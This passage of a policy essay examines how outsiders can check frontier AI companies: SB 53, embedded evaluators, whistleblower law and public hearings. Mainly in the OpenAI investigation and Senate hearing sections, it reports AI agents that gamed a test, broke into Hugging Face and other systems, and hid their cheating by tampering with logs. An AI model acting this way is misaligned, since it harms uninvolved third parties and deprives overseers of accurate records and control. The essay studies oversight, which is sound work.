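The state was also slow to set up its system for reporting incidents. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, written for companies' lawyers early in the year, says the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released the official system and was offering contact details in the meantime. In February, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law. He predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

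On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the fullest assessment so far, *Trust but Verify*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They see its main purpose as producing evidence, because governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

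That last recommendation is urgent because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report such a break-in under the law if nobody died and the model hadn't deceived the developer itself.

The assessment is well informed, but its writers are not neutral. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this study and the 2025 California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier report, also contributed to the study. People who helped design a policy may understand it especially well, but they also have a reason to think it is working. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

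On November 18, California proposed more legislation to close what it called a "gap" in federal oversight. The recommendations include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Models used only inside the company

A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. If it uses a new model only for its own research, such as building the next one, it doesn't have to tell the public that the model exists. Its framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, but this explanation covers the company's general approach rather than a particular model.

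The three states require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A company in California may choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. Much can change between summaries, and the laws don't specify what a summary must contain, so a company could report that it found the risk acceptable without describing what the model can do.

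European officials may learn about some of these models sooner. A developer that plans to offer a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release.

Bommasani and colleagues think oversight should cover internal use because AI models may deceive their developers or evade controls before release. They compare AI to biological research, where safety rules apply in the laboratory whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. Ziosi and colleagues say California will also need to address the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research. If that happened, the most important changes could take place inside a company before outsiders had a model to test.

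In 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suggested requiring developers to tell the public when a model still in development reaches a major new capability. A company could do this without explaining how it built the model, but rivals would still learn that the capability was possible.

Delaying public disclosure would reduce that harm. A developer could notify the state within days when an internal model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own framework, and notify the public three months later or when it releases the model, whichever comes first. If the best closed models are about four months ahead of the best open ones, as one estimate suggests, the company would keep the news secret for most of that lead. Officials could use those three months to ask questions, and the public could later check whether they had.

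## Can outsiders check a company's claims without publishing its secrets?

If a company tells the state that an internal model is safe, somebody still has to check the claim. The evidence may be a trade secret. Nobody can judge it without seeing it, but publishing it would destroy the trade secret. Companies usually solve this by disclosing the evidence confidentially, but the public then has to trust the few people who saw it.

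### Banks, auditors and courts

American regulators station government examiners inside the largest banks. The law requires the banks to open their books to the examiners, and the regulator can order changes. The examiners' findings stay secret, partly because a leaked warning could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had found many of the problems, but most depositors didn't know about them, and the Fed had been slow to force the bank to act.

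Financial auditors publish their opinion, but the company they audit pays them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. Evaluators of AI companies have no such inspector. Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an evaluator, and its compulsory audits start in 2028.

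Courts use protective orders, like the one the judge proposed for Coca-Cola's formulas. AI companies have accepted similar limits in copyright cases. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. In a separate case, lawyers for The New York Times spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers later erased some of the lawyers' work by accident.

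A judge can punish a company that refuses to cooperate, which no invited evaluator can do. But somebody has to sue first, the lawyers may look only for what helps their case, and a settlement can leave the evidence sealed.

### Six days at OpenAI

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers confidentially gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each decided which of its unpublished information could appear in the public report.

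In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they explain that OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August so it could answer their questions and provide more records, and the visits totaled six days.

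The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The researchers were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They were also not to examine a later episode, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought that episode was probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

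On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 agent logs, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. They got a nearly complete set of about 1,300 on the third visit. To estimate what was still missing, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They traced 99, but many logs had gaps or ended early. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

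Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team didn't understand how the agents had organized themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a much less accurate account.

Three people could not have read all the logs. A log of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, has roughly 750,000 words and would take about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 logs of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the logs were longer. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to analyze them. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" because it tended to accept the rogue agents' own view of what they were doing. The researchers did not catch the model lying,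 but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. It also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The researchers state at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

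The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In an unusually frank footnote, they wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A bank examiner has much less reason to worry about this, because a bank can't refuse the next examination.

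A company can discover problems it had overlooked when it prepares records for outsiders. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth case.

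### Promises and an accord

On September 12, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow development. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company's evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

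The self-regulation plan that AI leaders endorsed at the White House that month also calls for outside evaluators. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It calls for four layers of protection:

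- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from both sets of reviewers.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord adds a check by an outside evaluator, but the evaluator reports to the company's own directors. By Bovens's definition, this is weak accountability to the public, because the public cannot question or penalize the company.

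### The fight over publication

Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

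The fear is reasonable because METR evaluates several competitors. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would reduce the risk without limiting what they could publish. Having an employee watch the evaluators could do more damage, because staff may not speak freely in front of a colleague who might report to their managers.

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

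Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic generally doesn't share the architecture of its models with evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but it says it will try to share these details when there is a strong enough reason.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part of the August risk report about chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

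On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table compares them with Anthropic's terms and those of the Hugging Face investigation.

| Term | OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
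| Access | Six days on site, with records that OpenAI supplied | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data or legally privileged information and usually no model architecture | Four months, with selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Who chooses the evaluators? | OpenAI invited three researchers | Anthropic chose METR; the team consists of six METR employees | OpenAI chose Apollo, which is assembling a team of six |
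| What can the company redact? | Almost any unpublished information | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Can the company veto publication? | No veto announced | No | No general veto announced, but limits on using what staff say |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI | Yes, and METR can say whether they were justified | Yes, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

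The biggest difference is how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of the report if the engineer's word is the only evidence.

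Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

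These limits keep the access well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. But the terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, at least in that they allow more time and bar OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is embarrassing.

### What readers could not see

In October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, from which Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic predated the new terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

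Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but it could still have told readers that they reflected poorly on its monitoring.

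For its next assessment, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

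Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger. His argument is plausible for research methods, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping rivals slow.

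Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify everything Anthropic withheld. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. That uncertainty is safety data, and publishing it would not have shown a rival how to do anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

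The acceleration study began before the October agreement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information from it. The narrower categories may give readers more evidence in future reports, but Anthropic considers details of training and computing power commercially sensitive.

### Can a guest inspect the house?

Critics' most common objection is that the companies choose who examines them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, as the footnote in the Hugging Face report acknowledges. Money is a smaller problem for METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to their models. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract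 work.

A company can influence the results of outside reviews by choosing among good evaluators and deciding what each one studies. This influence is arguably limited, because few organizations have the skills and a developer that picked an obviously weak one would convince nobody. METR has also harshly criticized Anthropic's risk report in public, at a time when Anthropic could have blocked the review. A public body could reduce companies' influence by assigning evaluators from an approved list, even if the companies paid them.

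The companies can also withdraw access. No American law requires either one to have embedded evaluators, and the White House accord is voluntary. Evaluators have some protection because ending the arrangement would be embarrassing after such public promises. OpenAI's retreat from Altman's promise suggests this protection is limited, since a company can narrow access without ending it.

The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself called the comparison imperfect.

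Krell still preferred six evaluators to none. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. A small team can do good work on a narrow question, such as whether a particular test was sound. It is much less able to give general assurance that nothing is wrong, so it should state in its reports what it did not examine, as Apollo has promised to do.

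Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI companies' secrets don't make them a special case. She points out that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. Regulators in those industries can demand access by law. A similar power over AI developers would answer the critics better than any contract between a developer and a nonprofit.

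### Tests under secret rules

Government officials could be more independent examiners because their jobs do not depend on a company's goodwill. But the White House does not plan to publish the details of its pre-release cybersecurity assessment, so the public will have to trust officials as well as companies.

Some of this secrecy makes sense, since publishing the exact questions could spoil the test and help attackers. But officials can keep the questions secret and still publish the rules. Similarly, American bank regulators publish their manuals on what examiners should look for but keep each bank's results confidential.

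The Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests to estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It publishes each bank's results, but for years it kept important details of its models secret, partly so that banks could not tailor their business to the test. Banking groups sued over this secrecy in December 2024, and in 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models.

If both the rules and the results of an AI review are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the review was strict or lax, or whether officials treated a politically favored company more gently than its competitors. The White House could publish the kinds of harm it tests for, what happens when a model does badly, and how many models have done so. None of this would reveal a trade secret or help anyone attack a computer.

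### Insiders

Employees already know the secrets, so they can notice a problem that no evaluator thought to ask about. The American trade secret statute gives them immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking, or in a court filing made under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't collect extra damages or legal fees under the statute from an employee who signed such an agreement.

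The immunity has large gaps. It doesn't cover giving a trade secret to a newspaper, and it doesn't clearly cover reporting something dangerous but legal, which matters in an industry with few safety laws. It also may not get a lawsuit dismissed at the outset. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurance company's claim proceed against an employee who said he had taken documents to give to his lawyer, because the judge did not yet have enough facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

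California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. A frontier developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees would have to rely on more general laws.

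Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when a court might not enforce them, because few employees want to pay for a legal fight to find out. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. After the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

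Insiders can give general warnings without revealing trade secrets, but outsiders can't easily test those warnings without internal evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his argument that the problem lies in the companies' culture as well as in particular rules.

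OpenAI also fired three safety employees that fall. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Other employees may hesitate to be frank with the next team of evaluators, even though the firings do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for cooperating.

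Neither the federal immunity nor SB 53 lists private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. Anthropic has given its staff permission to share most information with METR as they would with a colleague. OpenAI employees who are not on the approved list do not have the same freedom to talk to Apollo. A legislature could fix this by protecting reports to embedded evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential.

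## When is a public hearing warranted, and what can it achieve?

Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can learn what a company keeps private, but neither can make its chief executive answer questions in public. A public hearing sometimes can. It is an official proceeding, open to the public, in which officials take evidence before a decision or as part of an investigation. Hearings have different purposes:

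- In a legislative inquiry, lawmakers question witnesses to find out what happened and whether the law should change.
- In a licensing hearing, a regulator decides whether one company may build or run a particular facility.
- In rulemaking, an agency gathers evidence and opinions about a rule for a whole industry.
- In local deliberation, the people of one place decide whether an activity should go ahead there, and on what terms.

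### Seven executives under oath

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Each said he did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The public learned nothing about nicotine from the answers, but each executive was now committed to a position that documents could later contradict. A more useful exchange that day concerned Victor DeNoble, who had been a scientist at Philip Morris. In the early 1980s he had found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it could cause dependence. Philip Morris stopped him from publishing, closed his laboratory, and kept him quiet with a confidentiality agreement. Contracts of this kind normally protect secrets such as recipes, but this one covered safety data. Under questioning, the company's chief executive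 agreed to release him from it, and DeNoble testified two weeks later.

In June the head of the FDA, David Kessler, told the subcommittee about Y-1, a tobacco plant that Brown & Williamson had developed to contain about twice the usual nicotine. His investigators had found it through a Brazilian patent and customs records.

The hearings deserve only part of the credit for what came next. Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994, but its lawyers had been preparing the case before the executives testified. Many of the most damaging papers came from a paralegal who had copied them at a law firm. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. Republicans won the House that November, Waxman lost his chairmanship, and Congress did not give the FDA power over tobacco until 2009. Still, the hearings freed a witness to speak and put sworn denials on the record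 while prosecutors, reporters and the states' lawyers were looking for evidence. The states' lawsuits then brought out millions of pages of company documents.

### Who can demand a nuclear hearing

The tobacco hearings took place because Waxman wanted them, and nobody had a right to them. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, lets anyone whose interests may be affected by a nuclear license ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing. For a new power reactor, the NRC generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles qualify. They have normally had 60 days to file a request. The request must raise at least one specific objection that could change the outcome, and support it with facts or expert opinion. A board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, hears the dispute.

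A company that wants to keep a document secret must give the NRC a sworn explanation. Even if the document contains a real trade secret, the NRC must weigh the harm to the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the decision. Objectors can ask to read proprietary papers under a protective order, sometimes before filing their objections. California's SB 53 includes neither this balancing test nor a way for objectors to request access under a protective order.

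A hearing can matter a great deal. In 1991 Louisiana Energy Services applied to build a uranium enrichment plant between two small, mostly black communities near Homer, Louisiana. A residents' group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, contested the application. In 1997 the board refused to authorize the license, partly because the NRC's staff had not properly examined evidence that race had influenced the choice of site. The commissioners overturned the board's order to investigate discrimination, but they agreed that the staff had to look more closely at the plant's effects on the two communities, including the relocation of the road that joined them. The company gave up on the plant in 1998.

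Hearings have since become simpler. In 2024 the NRC held its hearing on two test reactors in Tennessee entirely in writing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, set firm deadlines for licensing decisions and streamline public hearings. The filing rules may therefore change, but the NRC cannot repeal the statute that grants the right to request a hearing.

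### Open and closed sessions at the FDA

The FDA frequently asks committees of outside experts for advice, most often about whether to approve a particular drug or device. Federal law makes the meetings public unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers trade secrets. Under the FDA's rules, a meeting can have up to four parts: a hearing at which members of the public speak, an open discussion among the experts, a closed presentation of confidential data, and closed deliberations. A committee can therefore review a trade secret without closing the whole meeting.

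An advisory committee's advice usually comes before rulemaking and becomes part of the evidence, but the committee does not make rules itself. In ordinary American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule. The FDA's proposal on food additives is now at the comment stage. Formal rulemaking, which is rare, adds a hearing much like a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination.

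For example, the 2009 tobacco law required an FDA committee to study menthol cigarettes. The committee heard from the public in open sessions and discussed the manufacturers' confidential information in closed ones. In March 2011 it concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. Tobacco companies sued, complaining that some members also worked as expert witnesses against the industry and could exploit the secrets they had seen. A trial judge ruled for the companies in 2014, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2016 because it found the feared harm too speculative.

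The FDA did not propose a ban until 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Mixing open and closed sessions had let the experts use confidential evidence and still explain their conclusion in public, but it could not make the agency act on their advice.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that the experiments could create a dangerous microbe. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a critic of Harvard, called public hearings that June and July. Scientists argued with one another in front of television cameras and a packed room.

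The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, later extended. It had the city manager appoint a review board rather than trying to settle the science in those sessions. The members included a structural engineer, a doctor, a nurse and a former city councillor, and the chairman ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. They met for about four months, questioned scientists on both sides and held a debate in which each side could challenge the other.

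In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff and try to monitor whether experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and a city committee would oversee the work. The council put the main recommendations into an ordinance in February. The ordinance also applied to private companies, whereas the federal guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding.

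The board did its job well. People without specialist training understood a technical dispute and reached a decision that both the council and the universities could live with, though it delayed some experiments by about seven months. The feared epidemic never came, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. This outcome is limited evidence for public hearings, because the board might have reasoned just as carefully and still been wrong about the danger. Academic biologists also wanted to publish their methods, so hardly anyone was hiding anything from the board, an advantage that a board on AI would lack.

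### The Senate asks OpenAI

Congress began asking about OpenAI's agents soon after the company disclosed in July 2026 that they had broken into Hugging Face. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation ten days after the disclosure. In August, House members asked OpenAI for its logs. In a follow-up letter on September 2, Representative Greg Casar of Texas (Casar, 2026) called the company's reply "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs. According to Mother Jones, he also told Sam Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not public release.

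Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on September 9. He called it "reckless" to continue the test after seeing signs of trouble. According to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), he also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by October 1. Mother Jones reports that the questions covered why OpenAI had kept testing, what it had done to keep agents away from personal information, and every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

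These were mostly requests for safety data, and OpenAI could have listed its incidents without explaining how it trains a model. Its spokesman replied that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal, 2026).

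The subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. The senators therefore could not question anyone from OpenAI's leadership about the company's decisions, and its written answers were not due until the next day.

The best-informed witness was Chris Painter, president of METR. Two METR researchers had helped investigate the attack. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and those on the shared message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He said these agents had worked out ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that larger effort to cheat.

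A senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he said, explaining that researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable technical solution.

The hearing gave senators a clear public account of the incident, although METR's August report had already covered much of it. The hearing did not reveal who at OpenAI had decided to continue the test, or why. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many other incidents might never become public. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*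 that the session ended without agreement on next steps.

### Subpoenas, demands and a lawsuit

Altman could decline because he was invited rather than subpoenaed. A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum* (2026), sent to OpenAI in August, begins "You are ordered to appear". Officials can seek information from a company in several ways, which differ in what happens if the company refuses and in who can see the answer.

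| Tool | If the company refuses | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or invitation from a senator | Bad publicity | Whoever the senator shares them with |
| Congressional subpoena | Possible contempt proceedings | Lawmakers, who may publish them |
| Federal Trade Commission demand | The agency can ask a court to enforce it | Agency staff, generally in confidence |
| State attorney general's subpoena | The state can ask a court to enforce it | State lawyers, generally in confidence |
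| Lawsuit | A judge can order disclosure and punish refusal | Both sides' lawyers, and the public if the evidence comes out in open court |

Congress is best equipped to hold a public hearing because its committees do not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold a document, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in official proceedings. But an inquiry must have a legislative purpose, and lawmakers may not hold one merely to expose or punish somebody. If a witness defies a subpoena, the contempt case can also last beyond the end of the Congress that issued the subpoena.

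The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel answers, but it questions witnesses in private. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50 pages of demands each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety. That question is narrower than whether the company should have run a dangerous test at all.

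California has obtained the most revealing fact so far. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, and the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

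Hawley had asked for a list of such incidents three weeks before Bonta served that subpoena. The public learned the number because a state official could open a formal investigation and publish an allegation in court.

Even a subpoena did not get Bonta everything he wanted. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered it with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

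The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Myrow, who has covered many such cases, agreed that lawsuits can show what goes on inside a company, but only if the parties don't settle before trial. However, the tobacco companies' settlements with most states required them to make their documents public, and California should insist on the same condition if it settles.

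According to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Democrats will control both houses of Congress and their subpoena powers from January 3, 2027. They will have to decide how much of the questioning to do in public. When House committees arranged a private, transcribed interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip exports, Representative Gregory Meeks of New York said the interview was critical but "should not replace a public hearing". A private interview can cover secrets and removes the temptation to perform for the cameras, but he had a point, because voters can't judge the answers or the lawmakers who asked for them.

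### What should trigger a hearing?

No American law specifies when an AI developer must face a public hearing. A serious incident is the most obvious reason to hold one, and a death should not be required. When AI agents break into another company's computers during a test, they harm people who took no part in it, and those people can't find out why without the developer's records. A legislative inquiry with subpoena power would suit this case, as would an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. After a plane crash, the Board can compel evidence and hold a public hearing as part of its investigation, and the airline can't choose the investigators.

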